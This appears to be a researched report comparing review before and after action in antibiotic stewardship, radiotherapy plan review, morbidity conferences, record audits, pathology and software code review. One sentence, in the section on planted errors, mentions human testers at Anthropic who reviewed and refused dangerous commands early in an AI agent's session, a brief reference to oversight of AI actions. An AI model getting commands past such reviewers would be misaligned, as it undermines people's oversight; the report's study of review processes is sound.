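The effect on total antibiotic use is less clear than the paper's conclusion suggests. Compared with the same months a year earlier, use fell by about 4% under the 72-hour review and didn't change under the earlier review. But use was almost the same under the two reviews, at 925 and 931 days of therapy per 1,000 days that patients spent in hospital. Most of the apparent difference comes from the comparison months, when use was 965 for the 72-hour review and 927 for the earlier one.

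Neither review covered all eligible patients. The pharmacists had other work and reviewed only 31.3% of them. In a survey, 25 of 80 doctors said they had at least once chosen a drug outside the study to avoid the pharmacist. The share was higher under the 72-hour review (38%) than under the earlier one (26%), so doctors also evade checks that can't hold up a prescription.

### Hospitals that gave up preauthorization

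The Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania got worse results after it stopped requiring approval for many antibiotics in June 2009 and began reviewing three of them once doctors had prescribed them. Mehta, Haynes and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of Prior Authorization and Prospective Audit with Feedback for Antimicrobial Stewardship*, compared the two years before the change with the two years after, covering 55,336 patients. Use of one group of broad-spectrum drugs had been falling by 4.0 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days each month. After the change, it rose by 0.8 a month, and patients stayed in hospital longer.

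Total antibiotic use had been falling by 9.75 a month before the change. Mehta and colleagues report an increase of 9.65 a month afterward. If this figure is a change in the trend, like their figure for the broad-spectrum group, total use levelled off.

The study has no second hospital for comparison, but some drugs at the same hospital still needed approval. Jenkins (2015), in *Prior Authorization versus Prospective Audit with Provider Feedback*, notes that the evidence from these drugs is mixed. Use of the broad-spectrum antibiotics among them didn't change significantly, which suggests that ending preauthorization for the others mattered. But use of the antifungal drugs among them began to rise, so something else may have affected prescribing.

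Calgary's hospitals ended preauthorization in May 2022, when they adopted a new electronic record system. Zeggil, Nickonchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the impact of discontinuation of formulary prior authorization on antibiotic prescribing*, compared Calgary's hospitals with hospitals in Edmonton, which didn't use preauthorization. They found no significant change in use of the restricted antibiotics, but the trend was upward, and with only about eight months of data after the change, they could have missed a moderate increase. They also cite a study by Jang and colleagues in which antibiotic use rose immediately after a hospital ended preauthorization, especially in intensive care.

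These studies disagree partly because preauthorization reduces the number of patients who start treatment, while later review reduces how long treatment lasts. Total use is the number of patients multiplied by the average length of treatment. Suppose 300 patients would each take an antibiotic for 8 days, or 2,400 days in all. If preauthorization prevents 50 of them from starting, the total falls to 2,000. Later review lowers the total to 1,800 if it shortens treatment to 6 days, but only to 2,100 if it shortens treatment to 7. The better system depends on whether a hospital's doctors start too many treatments or continue them for too long.

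The hospitals also differed in what replaced preauthorization. The Johns Hopkins trial included patients on any antibiotic, while Pennsylvania reviewed only three drugs, though it had released many more from preauthorization. Calgary had no later review for the first eight months. When its pharmacists reviewed 133 patients in a pilot, they wanted to change the treatment of only 13, or 9.8%. With so few errors to correct, neither system could have made much difference there.

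Using both preauthorization and later review can improve both the start and the end of treatment. Anderson and colleagues describe a randomised trial of 15 community hospitals in which antibiotic use fell most in hospitals that combined later review with strict preauthorization overseen by infection specialists. Many US children's hospitals also use both. *Strategies, personnel, and diversity of pediatric antimicrobial stewardship programs* reports that 53% of surveyed programmes relied mainly on later review, 42% on a mixture and 5% mainly on preauthorization.

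### Whether audits improve the care of other patients

Review after treatment begins takes a lot of specialists' time, so hospitals would like doctors to apply what they learn from one audit to their other patients. Two Dutch studies of urology wards tested whether doctors did so and found different results.

*Automatic day-2 intervention by a multidisciplinary antimicrobial stewardship-team* (Dik, Hendrix and colleagues, 2015) describes a hospital where a computer alerted a specialist when a patient had been on certain antibiotics for 48 hours. The specialist went to the ward and agreed on a treatment with the patient's doctor, which took 10–15 minutes. Fewer than one in five patients on the ward had such an audit, yet after a year the whole ward's antibiotic use was 22% lower than expected from its earlier trend.

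The share of patients who received any antibiotic also fell, to about 13% below the predicted level. An audit on day 2 comes too late to prevent a patient from starting treatment, so this drop suggests doctors had changed how they prescribed. They may have learned from the conversations, or prescribed more carefully because they knew their prescriptions would be audited. The study compared the ward only with its own past, so another change at the hospital could explain part of the drop.

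In *Positive effects of audit and feedback on antimicrobial use in hospitalized patients*, Engel-Dettmers, Al Naiemi and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the wider effect at another hospital. The 127 patients they audited used about 19% fewer antibiotics than similar patients in earlier years and went home 1.3 days sooner. But neither the wards' total antibiotic use nor the share of patients on antibiotics changed significantly.

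Engel-Dettmers and colleagues suspect that the way they gave advice explains their result. Their specialists spoke to doctors by telephone for about 6 minutes per patient. During the visits that Dik and colleagues studied, doctors raised another 19 patients whom the computer hadn't flagged, but nobody did so by telephone. The telephone audits also changed fewer treatments (53%, compared with 75% for the visits). Another possible explanation is that the wards they telephoned already used few antibiotics and had less to improve.

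In both studies the auditors chose patients who were still on antibiotics after two days, and many of the patients they left out took them only briefly. Doctors might learn more about how they choose the first drug from an audit of a random sample, or the audit might waste time on patients whose treatment was about to end anyway.

An audit may also lose its effect when it stops. *Impact of a post-prescription audit and feedback antimicrobial stewardship intervention* studied bedside audits of one group of powerful antibiotics over six months. Inappropriate prescribing fell by 11% in the first month but later rose by 14.9%, apparently when the audits stopped. Medicare's auditors influenced even admissions they never examined, but they could take back money, while a specialist who can only give advice depends on doctors being willing to follow it.

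### What a radiotherapy plan contains

A radiotherapy plan sets out where to aim radiation and how much to give. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* (Baroudi, Brock and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team makes one. Staff first outline the tumour and the nearby healthy organs on a CT scan, a step called *contouring*. A planner then chooses the angles, shapes and strengths of the beams, trying to give the tumour its prescribed dose while keeping each organ below its limit. Software can now draft the outlines and the beam settings.

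Too much radiation can injure or kill the patient, and too little can leave the tumour alive. Physicists check whether the numbers in the plan match the prescription, but a plan that matches can still direct radiation at the wrong tissue. In *peer review*, other cancer doctors judge whether the outlines and the dose make sense.

Vijayakumar, Duggar and colleagues (2019), in *Chasing Zero Harm in Radiation Oncology*, describe how their department reviews radiotherapy plans for complex cases before treatment. The group hears the patient's history, examines the outlines of the tumour, reads an automatic scorecard that compares the doses with agreed limits, and looks at how the radiation spreads through the body. The doctors then vote to approve the plan, approve it with minor changes, or send it back. Each review takes about 8 minutes. In a series of 73 cases, 8.2% needed a new plan and another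 23.3% needed minor changes.

Many departments traditionally reviewed radiotherapy plans at a weekly meeting, after treatment had begun. Patients usually have many sessions, so if reviewers find a fault after 5 sessions out of 30, they can still correct the other 25. But some treatments give a few large, precisely aimed doses, and a patient having three sessions could finish before the weekly meeting. Kosak and Phillips, in *Prospective Peer Review of Nearly 1,000 Courses of Stereotactic Body and Intracranial Radiation*, found that review before the start led to revisions in 15–20% of these short courses, and the rate didn't fall as the programme matured.

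Radiotherapy reviewers gain much less from waiting than antibiotic reviewers do. In the first week they see some new images of the patient's position, but nothing comparable to a culture result that shows which drug will work. Correcting a radiotherapy plan also takes much more work once treatment has begun. A doctor can change an antibiotic by writing a new order, but a radiotherapy team may have to redesign the plan, approve it, test it on the machine and reschedule the patient.

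### Reviews before and after the first session

Radiotherapy departments at Indiana University moved from weekly to daily review in October 2017. Shiue, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Retrospective Versus Prospective Peer Review in a Multisite Academic Radiation Department*, followed 1,124 plans through the change:

| | Weekly review | Daily review |
|---|---|---|
| Plans reviewed | 611 | 513 |
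| Reviewed before treatment | 5.6% | 75.4% |
| Reviewers raised any concern | 5.2% | 8.6% |
| Reviewers raised a major concern | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Share of all concerns that led to a revision | 31.3% | 84.1% |
| Share of major concerns that led to a revision | 50% | 90.5% |

The teams therefore revised 1.6% of all plans under weekly review and 7.2% under daily review. Most of the difference came from how often doctors revised a plan after a reviewer raised a concern. Under weekly review, doctors left half of the plans with major concerns unchanged, even though the reviewers had recommended revising them before the next session.

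Shiue and colleagues attribute this to "workflow inertia", the extra work of changing a plan once treatment is under way. They think it also discouraged reviewers from raising concerns. Reviewing plans earlier didn't delay treatment. The median wait from the planning scan to the first session was eight working days under both systems.

Other things changed along with the timing of the reviews. The weekly meetings were in the evening and used screenshots of the plans, while the daily ones were at midday, lasted no more than half an hour and used the planning software itself. Reviewers may have noticed more because they were less tired and could see more. Some may also have raised more concerns because they knew the department wanted the new system to work.

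Two other departments found an effect in the same direction. Dragojević, Hoopes and colleagues (2024), in *Radiation Oncology Peer Review in a Community Setting*, report on 3,691 patients, about half of whom had their plans reviewed before treatment. Review changed only about 17 of those plans (0.9%) and about 4 of the plans reviewed after treatment began (0.2%). The later changes were more serious, as one would expect if doctors tolerate minor faults once treatment has begun.

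*The Impact of Transitioning to Prospective Contouring and Planning Rounds* (Surucu, Bajaj and colleagues, 2019) reports that when reviewers at Loyola University met after treatment had started, they recommended minor changes for 0.6% of 1,623 patients and no major changes. After the department moved to daily reviews before treatment, they recommended major changes for 2.6% of 4,759 patients and minor changes for another 2.1%. Most of the new reviews took place before anyone had designed the beams, when correcting an outline meant less rework.

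How often reviewers recommend changes to radiotherapy plans varies widely between departments. A 2025 meta-analysis by Jomy and colleagues, reported in Healio's *More than a quarter of radiotherapy treatment plans change following peer review*, combined 55 publications covering 96,444 reviews. Reviewers recommended changes in 28% of cases and major changes in 12%. The rate of recommended major changes differed significantly with the timing of the review. In one of the studies, doctors carried out only 59% of the recommendations.

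Who reviews a plan may matter as much as when they review it. *Radiologist Involvement in Radiation Oncology Peer Review* (Hughes, Razavian and colleagues, 2024) found that reviews led to changes in 49.4% of plans when a radiologist, a specialist in reading scans, took part, and in 25.0% when none did. These figures come from different studies, which may have covered different kinds of cases.

More changes don't necessarily make patients healthier. A reviewer who can easily ask for changes may ask for some that make no difference. *Optimizing peer review rounds in radiation oncology* (2026), a review by Canadian researchers, found no direct evidence that peer review improves survival, controls tumours better or reduces side effects. In the comparisons, however, doctors acted on more of the advice when it came before treatment.

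### Errors planted in review meetings

The number of changes doesn't show how many faults reviewers miss. To measure that, Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly inserted treatment plans with deliberate errors at random among the real ones in review meetings (*A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, 2020). The doctors detected 55% of the errors. They were more likely to notice errors in plans that came up early in the meeting, much as Anthropic's testers refused more of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session.

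Combining this catch rate with the Indiana figures gives a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 55% of serious faults, and doctors revise 90.5% of the plans flagged before treatment and 50% of those flagged after it has begun, early review corrects about half of all serious faults and late review about 28%. This assumes that reviewers catch faults equally well at both times and that doctors would respond to the planted errors as they did to the real concerns.

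Long meetings may be part of the problem. *Validation of a Novel Data-Driven Algorithm to Detect Atypical Prescriptions* cites an average of 2.7 minutes of peer review per plan. At that rate, a list of 40 patients takes nearly two hours. The Canadian review describes a department where doctors reviewed plans individually instead of in a group. This cut physician time per plan from 20.5 minutes to 9.7 without significantly changing how many plans they revised. Dragojević and colleagues suggest that individual reviewers may also be more candid, because they don't have to disagree with a colleague in public.

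A checklist can also help reviewers catch more errors. *Development and validation of a checklist for use with automatically generated radiotherapy plans* tested physicists on plans drafted by software. They detected 25% of errors that made the overall dose too high or too low without a checklist, and 75% with one. Even with the checklist, only 17% of trainees noticed when the radiation didn't cover the intended tissue properly, compared with all of the physicists.

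A department that can't review every plan in advance can still review some. Since 2018, the Cleveland Clinic has held a weekly online meeting to review randomly selected cases before treatment. Like an audit, the meeting covers only a sample, but reviewers can catch a fault in those plans before the patient receives any radiation. The meeting can improve other plans only if doctors apply what they learn there.

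## Case conferences and sampled patient records in medicine

When a specialist reviews an antibiotic or a radiotherapy plan, the patient usually still has treatment to come. Hospitals also review cases after the patient has gone home or died, when only later patients can benefit. Doctors sometimes meet to discuss cases that ended badly, or reviewers read a sample of patients' records and count the harms they find.

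### From Codman's cards to the case conference

The Boston surgeon Codman complained in *A Study in Hospital Efficiency* (1918) that hospital trustees had their accounts audited but never checked whether treatment had worked. He wanted hospitals to keep an "end result card" for every patient, listing the symptoms, the diagnosis before treatment, the treatment, any complications, the final diagnosis and the patient's condition each year afterward. A reviewer then recorded a cause for each imperfect result, such as poor skill, poor judgment, a wrong diagnosis or an incurable disease. Codman estimated that the head of a 60-bed service could review a week's cards in an hour.

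Codman reviewed the outcomes of all 337 patients treated at his small hospital between 1911 and 1916. He published 123 adverse outcomes, according to *The evolution of the surgery morbidity and mortality conference* (Russell, 2025). But he was judging his own work, and after listing his errors of skill, he concluded that the hospital needed "not more skill, but more patients". He admitted that readers had only his word for the results, and thought trustees should have such reports audited.

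Few hospitals wanted to copy Codman. He said this was because most doctors' results were no better than their colleagues', so they had little to gain from a comparison that would also take a lot of unpaid time. He made things worse at a public meeting in 1915 by unveiling a cartoon of Boston's doctors getting rich at the expense of gullible patients. The local medical society asked him to step down as chair of its surgical section.

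Anaesthesiologists had more success with private discussion among colleagues. Russell regards the Anesthesia Mortality Committee, founded in Philadelphia in 1935, as the first modern case conference. Doctors volunteered their own cases, mostly deaths soon after surgery. Other reviews collected deaths more systematically. Beecher and Todd's *A study of the deaths associated with anesthesia and surgery* (1954) examined 7,977 deaths among 599,548 patients at ten university hospitals. They knew the total number of patients, so they could calculate that about one in 75 had died. Phillips, Frazier and colleagues, in *The Baltimore Anesthesia Study Committee* (1960), judged anaesthesia the main cause of 6.3% of 1,024 deaths after surgery.

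The routine version is the *morbidity and mortality conference*, where "morbidity" means complications. US programmes that train specialists have had to hold these conferences since 1983, but their directors disagree about the main aim. Aaronson, Wittels and colleagues (2015) surveyed 151 programme directors for *Morbidity and Mortality Conference in Emergency Medicine Residencies*. Of these, 35% said the main aim was to discuss bad outcomes, 31% to find faults in the system, and 17% to find errors in doctors' thinking.

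### What a list of bad outcomes leaves out

A case usually reaches the conference because a doctor remembers that a patient died or had a complication and reports it. *Evolving from Morbidity and Mortality to a Case-based Error Reduction Conference* lists haphazard collection of cases and faulty recall among the method's old weaknesses. Hutter, Rowell and colleagues (2006), in *Identification of Surgical Complications and Deaths*, measured how much one surgical division missed in a year. They compared the cases that surgeons reported for the conference with those that a trained nurse found by reviewing a 24% sample of patients:

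| | Surgeons' reports | Nurse's sample |
|---|---|---|
| Patients covered | 5,905 | 1,439 |
| Patients who died | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| Complication rate | 6.4% | 28.9% |

If the sample was representative, about 115 of the 5,905 patients died, and the surgeons reported 53. A higher share of major operations in the nurse's sample could explain some of the gap, but is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference in complications.

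Even a complete list of bad outcomes would leave out errors that did no harm. Suppose a ward gives the wrong dose of a drug 50 times and two patients are harmed. The conference can discuss at most those two cases, although staff could learn just as much about how the mistake happens from the other 48. Voluntary error reports have roughly the opposite problem. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a US non-profit, says in *Introduction to Trigger Tools for Identifying Adverse Events* that staff report only 10–20% of errors, and that 90–95% of the reported errors did no harm.

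A conference also can't show how often something goes wrong. If 10 of 1,000 patients die after one operation and 3 of 100 die after another, the doctors at the conference will hear about more deaths from the first, though the second has three times the death rate. To compare the rates, they would have to count the survivors as well.

### Reading a random sample of records

*Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (Brennan, Leape and colleagues, 1991) reports on the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which drew 30,121 records at random from 51 randomly chosen hospitals in New York State. The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, describes the study's two-stage review in its critique, *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate*. To save doctors' time, screeners first searched each record for any of 18 signs of a possible injury from treatment.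 Two physicians then independently read the flagged records and judged whether treatment had caused an injury and whether the care had been substandard.

Brennan and colleagues estimated that treatment had injured 3.7% of patients in 1984, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.2% to 4.2%. They attributed 27.6% of the injuries to negligence, or about 1% of all hospital stays. The true figure could be higher because the physicians missed any injury that left none of the 18 signs.

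IHI's Global Trigger Tool, developed in 2003, is a cheaper method that a hospital can repeat every month. The hospital draws about 20 records at random. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, nurses or pharmacists spend up to 20 minutes on each, looking for "triggers" that often accompany harm. For example, an emergency dose of glucose may mean a patient had too much insulin, and a sharp fall in haemoglobin may mean bleeding. A doctor then decides whether harm occurred. IHI says the tool is meant to track the rate of harm over time, not to find every case.

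A hospital that reviews 20 records a month can't learn much from a single month. If treatment harms 25% of patients, a sample of 20 will usually include two to nine of them. After a year, the hospital has 240 records and can estimate the rate to within about 5 or 6 percentage points, which is enough to notice a large change.

Reviewers using the tool count harm whether or not anyone made a mistake, so they include a patient who bleeds after a well-performed operation. Random selection solves the conference's problem with rates, but the reviewers still leave out harmless errors, such as giving the wrong drug to a patient who then feels fine.

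The inspector general of the US health department used a similar two-stage review on 770 randomly chosen Medicare patients. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* reports that 25% suffered harm during hospital stays that ended in October 2018. The harm was temporary for about half of them, and for the rest it prolonged their stay or was more serious. The rate had been 27% ten years earlier, but the sample's margin of error is about 3 points, so the drop could be due to chance. The physicians judged 43% of the harm preventable.

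### How far the result depends on the reviewer

Gutierrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson (2026), in *Prevalence of Adverse Events in Mexico*, found an even higher rate. They used the Global Trigger Tool at three Mexican hospitals, reading every eligible record from four months instead of a small random sample. Of 3,354 adult patients, 36.6% had suffered harm from their care, and this harm contributed to 179 deaths.

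One physician did both stages of the review. To check this work, a nurse independently read 35 of the records and agreed on 30, or 85.7%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, since most patients suffer no harm and two careless reviewers would often both answer "no". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Gutierrez-Mendoza and colleagues report a kappa of 0.59, which they call moderate agreement. This implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 65% of the records. The physician also counted harm only if the notes documented it, even when a trigger and the patient's outcome strongly suggested harm, so hospitals that keep poor records can look safer.

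The list of triggers can matter even more than the reviewer. Ul Hassan, Asif and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Frequency of Inpatient Adverse Events*, tried two lists on 100 records each at a hospital in South Asia, with 96 records in common. The same doctor found one case of harm using a list adapted from an earlier study and 30 cases, in 22 patients, using one adapted from the Global Trigger Tool. The doctor had already seen most of the records when using the second list, which may have helped a little. The earlier study had found harm in 10% of 620 records, so the first list can be useful elsewhere.

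Norway and Sweden use the Global Trigger Tool routinely in all hospitals. A hospital can compare its own results over time if it keeps the same method, but differences between the rates in New York, the Medicare sample and Mexico are weak evidence of which hospitals were safer.

### Second readings in pathology

Pathologists examine tissue under a microscope to decide, for example, whether a lump is cancer. A second pathologist can look at the same slide years later and see what the first one saw. Reviewers can therefore count errors without waiting for a patient to be harmed.

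AHRQ's *Focused review is more effective than random review in discovering errors* summarises a study by Raab and colleagues, who compared two ways of choosing cases. AHRQ is a US agency for health research. One pathology service reread random cases for five years, then spent a year rereading cases from five areas in which diagnosis is especially difficult:

| | Random review | Targeted review |
|---|---|---|
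| Cases reread | nearly 7,500 | 380 |
| Errors found | 195 (2.6%) | 50 (13.2%) |
| Major errors | 27 (0.4%) | 12 (3.2%) |
| Cases with harm to the patient | 11 | 18 |
| Cases with moderate harm | 2 | 2 |

A major error was one likely to affect treatment, such as calling a cancer benign. Reviewers found one for every 32 cases they reread in the targeted review and one for every 278 in the random review. AHRQ says the 18 harmful cases were 46% of the major errors, which can't be right, since there were only 12 major errors. The percentage would fit if the researchers had followed up about 39 of the 50 errors.

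Like random tax audits, the random review also allowed an estimate of the total number of major errors. It covered 3.5% of the service's cases and found 27 major errors, which suggests about 770 over the five years. Choosing the right targets is hard, and the targeted review found no major errors in two of the five areas.

Many pathology departments reread every cancer diagnosis, but a department that rereads only those diagnoses will never find the cases in which the first pathologist missed a lesion. Paxton (2015) reports that such cases account for up to 70% of diagnostic errors.

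*Prospective peer review in surgical pathology* (1995) compares review before and after release at a different laboratory. For six months, a second pathologist read all 2,694 diagnostic biopsies before the laboratory released the reports. This review found major errors in 32 cases (1.2%), while a retrospective audit of 480 cases from an earlier six months had found them in 8 (1.7%). The difference could easily be chance, and the audit wasn't limited to biopsies, so there is no sign that reviewers recognised errors better at either time. But advance review kept the 32 wrong reports from reaching doctors. The audit covered under a tenth of the earlier cases, and if its rate held for the rest, it left out about 85 other cases with major errors.

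The second readings took about four hours of pathologists' time a day. Assuming 125 working days, that is roughly 16 hours for each major error. Biopsy reports took 1.50 days on average instead of 1.44, a delay of less than an hour and a half. The average for all specimens rose from 1.62 days to 1.79, so reports on specimens that nobody reread must have been delayed more. The second readings may have taken pathologists away from their other work.

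The College of American Pathologists' guideline *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction in Surgical Pathology and Cytology* (2015) allows review before or after the report, as long as it happens before the patient's definitive treatment. Until then, it is usually still possible to recover from a wrong diagnosis. The guideline doesn't specify what share of cases to review, and it warns that the second opinion is sometimes the wrong one. According to Paxton, the panel looked at more than 800 studies and found only five that compared different types of review.

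### Knowing how the case ended

A reviewer who knows that a patient died may think the death was easier to foresee than it was, which psychologists call *hindsight bias*. *Outcome bias* means judging a decision by its result instead of by what the doctor knew at the time. Codman judged his own decisions this way after five of his patients died in the hospital. He called the operations "necessarily errors of judgment, because they resulted in failure", even though he had known that each patient's chances were very small and had operated because the patients were suffering unbearably.

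In an experiment published in 1991, Caplan, Posner and Cheney tested outcome bias by asking 112 anaesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases in which a patient had been injured. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one.

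This bias is a serious problem for conferences, because nearly every case they discuss ended badly. Doctors may learn to avoid a good treatment that happened to fail. The bias also casts doubt on estimates of preventable harm, because the reviewers who make them know what happened to the patient. A hospital could reduce it by hiding the outcome from reviewers or mixing in similar cases that went well. Pathologists can avoid much of it by rereading a slide without knowing what happened to the patient.

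### Harm that leads to no change

The inspector general later asked hospitals what they had done about the harm its reviewers found in the Medicare sample. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that, of 266 cases of harm, hospitals had failed to record 49% in their own reporting systems, and another 16% were unclear. In almost half of the missed cases, staff hadn't considered the event to be harm.

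Hospitals had recorded the other 94 cases. The inspector general had enough information on 48 of them to see what happened next. Hospitals had investigated 17 of those, and 11 of the investigations led to an improvement such as staff training or closer monitoring. Hospitals often said they hadn't investigated because the harm was a known complication or wasn't preventable. That may be true of many cases, but it is hard to be sure without investigating.

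HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* made four recommendations to federal agencies, including one for a common definition of harm. OIG's tracker lists all four as unimplemented and one of them as closed.

### Whether audits and conferences improve care

There is no good evidence that conferences make patients safer. *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference* explains that researchers struggle to separate the effect of a meeting from everything else that affects a hospital's results.

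Evidence is much better for *audit and feedback*, in which someone measures how often doctors or nurses follow a standard and tells them the result. The latest edition of Cochrane's review *Audit and feedback*, published in 2026, covers research up to June 2020 and includes 292 randomised trials. Most compared audit and feedback with no audit, so they don't show whether advance approval would have worked better.

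The median improvement was 2.7 percentage points, and a quarter of the outcomes stayed the same or got worse. The average, which gave more weight to larger trials, was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). If doctors had been following a guideline for 60% of their patients, an average improvement would raise that to about 66%.

Feedback worked better when doctors had more room to improve, when it covered their own work instead of their team's, and when it compared them with the best performers. Including a plan for improvement and involving a respected colleague whom the doctor already knew also helped. The Dutch specialists who visited urologists to discuss antibiotics had better results than those who telephoned, which fits Cochrane's finding that interactive feedback works better. Most of these findings come from comparing different trials, so they are less certain than the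 overall effect. One of these findings, that repeated feedback had less effect, surprised the reviewers. Perhaps researchers repeated feedback mainly where habits were hard to change.

Audits may also help reduce tests and treatments that do patients little good. *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* combined six trials and found an odds ratio of 0.82. If 30% of patients had been receiving such care, that would lower the share to about 26%. The evidence is of low certainty, and results varied so much between trials that an audit in a new setting could plausibly have no effect or be followed by an increase in such care.

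## Software changes reviewed before or after they are merged

Programmers can often undo a faulty change after they find it, whereas a doctor who audits old records can help only later patients. Programmers keep their code in a *version control* system, which records each change as a *commit* that shows the lines removed and added. A team *merges* a change by adding it to the shared copy of the code. Someone can *revert* the change by making a new commit that restores the old lines, which often takes only a few minutes.

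Reverting restores the code but doesn't undo what the code has already done. Suppose the company with 10,000 daily plans updates its refund program, and the new version pays every refund twice. If a colleague notices before the company starts using the new version, a revert fixes the problem completely. Once the new version is in use, a revert stops further double payments but doesn't bring back the money. If a faulty change deletes customer records, the company needs a backup to restore them. If a programmer commits a password by mistake, anyone who copied the code still has the password after a revert, so the company must replace it.

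For many faults, the recovery window lasts until the team releases the code, so the team can review a change either before merging it or between the merge and the release.

### Apache's two policies

The volunteers who develop the Apache web server have reviewed changes both before and after merging them. InfoQ's *A case study of Apache peer/code review processes* quotes the project's definitions. Under *review-then-commit*, a change needs at least three binding votes in favour and no vetoes. Under *commit-then-review*, developers make changes at will, and colleagues can veto them afterward. Apache's glossary recommends commit-then-review for rapid prototyping, but warns that it may let more bugs through because nobody has to review a change.

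A slide by Roy Fielding, one of Apache's founders, titled *Commit-then-Review 1998*, lists the reasons for moving to that policy. Advance review had broken up the main developers' time, and reviews didn't match the hours people worked. For example, a volunteer who wrote a fix on Sunday might be back at a paid job by the time the third vote arrived. The slide also lists an imbalance in who contributed. The new policy relied on "lazy consensus", which treats silence as agreement when nobody is likely to object.

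*Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby, German and colleagues, 2014) describes how open-source projects review changes before or after merging them. Only trusted developers may commit a change before it is reviewed. The version control system emails every commit, with the changed lines, to a mailing list, and the project expects its core developers to review every commit. Everyone else emails a proposed change, called a *patch*, and waits for a reply.

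As a compromise between the two policies, Apache also lets a core developer post a change, set a deadline for comments, and treat silence as approval. This limits the wait, but the developer can't tell whether colleagues approved of the change or never looked at it.

### What reviewers replied to, and how fast

Rigby and colleagues compared the review policies of 25 open-source projects and analysed years of email from six large ones. All six reviewed some changes in advance, and four also had enough later review to measure. The table gives the range of the projects' medians:

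| | Review, then commit | Commit, then review |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first reply | 2.3–6.5 hours | 1.9–4.0 hours |
| Time to last comment | 23–46 hours | 5.6–19.4 hours |
| Issues raised per review | 1–2 | 1 |
| Lines changed | 11–32 | 12–35 |
| Author's time with the project | 275–564 days | 558–1,269 days |

Reviewers who checked changes after they were merged replied quickly. Three quarters of their first replies came within about 13 hours, and only 2–3% of issues came up more than a week after the commit. A project that releases a new version every month can therefore revert most of the faulty changes its reviewers find before they reach users. On a website that deploys each change within an hour, more than half of those faults would be live before anyone replied.

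These times cover only changes that received a reply. On Apache, 74% of patches sent for advance review received a reply, but only 8% of commits did. The figures were 97% and 8% on Subversion, a version control system, and 34% and 6% on FreeBSD, an operating system.

By custom, developers comment on a commit only when they have something to add, so Rigby and colleagues take a reply as a sign that someone saw a possible problem. The 92% of commits without a reply include some that a colleague read and found sound, some with faults that a colleague overlooked, and some that nobody opened. The archive doesn't distinguish between these cases, so neither the share of commits reviewed nor the catch rate can be calculated from it.

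Indirect evidence suggests that reviewers kept up with the commits. The number of commits that drew replies rose and fell with the total number of commits, with a correlation of 0.80 on Apache and similar figures on Subversion and FreeBSD. One Apache developer had feared that the policy would turn into "commit-then-whatever". Most of the reviewing depended on very few people. In a typical month, Apache had 18 reviews of changes already committed, and its most active reviewers each took part in about 13 of them.

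Developers also neglect advance review, but with different results. They ignored about a quarter of the patches sent to Apache and two thirds of those sent to FreeBSD. In interviews, developers said they would rather ignore a patch than rush through it and miss a serious flaw. An ignored patch can't break anything, but the project may lose a good fix, just as it would if a reviewer had wrongly rejected the patch.

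Rigby and colleagues also used a statistical model to compare the policies, allowing for the size of the change, the number of reviewers, and the experience of the people involved. On Apache, reviews after merging took 37% less time than reviews before merging and raised 26% fewer issues. Reviewers may look less closely at code that has already been merged, or trusted developers may make fewer mistakes in ways the model doesn't capture.

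The number of reviewers had a larger effect than anything else about the change. Doubling the number of reviewers was associated with 46% more issues, but also with a review that lasted more than twice as long. Difficult changes probably attract more reviewers and have more problems, so adding a reviewer to an ordinary change might have a smaller effect.

The study by Rigby and colleagues doesn't show whether more bugs reach users when changes are reviewed before or after they are merged. Open-source developers didn't record how many defects they found in review, so Rigby and colleagues counted comments on specific lines of code, and some of those comments were only questions. They also didn't trace bugs in released versions back to the type of review. Apache's warning about commit-then-review is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it.

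### A simulation and a survey

In *Comparing pre‐commit reviews and post‐commit reviews using process simulation*, Baum, Kortum and colleagues (2017) used a computer simulation of a software team to compare reviewing changes before and after they are committed, under varying team circumstances. They found that the better policy depends on the circumstances, and that in many situations the difference is too small to matter in practice.

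The model's results depend on the numbers put into it. Baum, posting as Tobias B. (2016) in *Review before or after code commit, which is better?*, said that the researchers had no measurements from a real project for many of these numbers. They had checked the model mainly by showing it to practitioners. Two of these reviewed it in detail, one used to each policy. Baum added that with better data they would probably have analysed the data instead of building a model. The result is a reason to doubt that one policy is always much better, but a team can't use it to predict its own defect rate.

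Practitioners see review after merging mainly as a way to save time. *Does code review speed matter for practitioners?* (Kudrjavets and Rastogi, 2023) surveyed 75 people, 39 who worked only on companies' private code and 36 who worked on open-source projects.

| | Company developers | Open-source developers |
|---|---|---|
| Think later review can speed up merging | 64% | 48% |
| Think later review can improve job satisfaction | 46% | 24% |
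| Would not give up code quality for speed | 69% | 91% |
| Would not give up security for speed | 82% | 100% |
| Think having a review process is valuable | 92% | 94% |

Company developers may like reviewing changes after merging more because they feel the delays more. Kudrjavets and Rastogi, who have both worked in industry, describe programmers waiting hours or days for someone to approve a one-line correction. They have also seen senior developers approve each other's work immediately to "satisfy the process". A company that requires advance approval may therefore merge some changes that are recorded as reviewed but that nobody ever reviewed.

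Among respondents, 56% of the company developers and 41% of the open-source developers thought a project's needs could justify committing code with no review at all. The researchers give the example of a fault that stops everyone else from working, where waiting for approval could do more harm than a mistaken fix. These are opinions from a small group, though, and they don't show what happens to software when a team changes its policy.

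### Holding edits on Wikipedia

Wikipedia is a useful comparison because anyone can restore an earlier version of an article. Most editions publish an edit at once and let other editors correct or remove it. Some have adopted FlaggedRevs, a system that can hold edits by new or anonymous contributors until a trusted editor approves them. Until then, readers see the last approved version.

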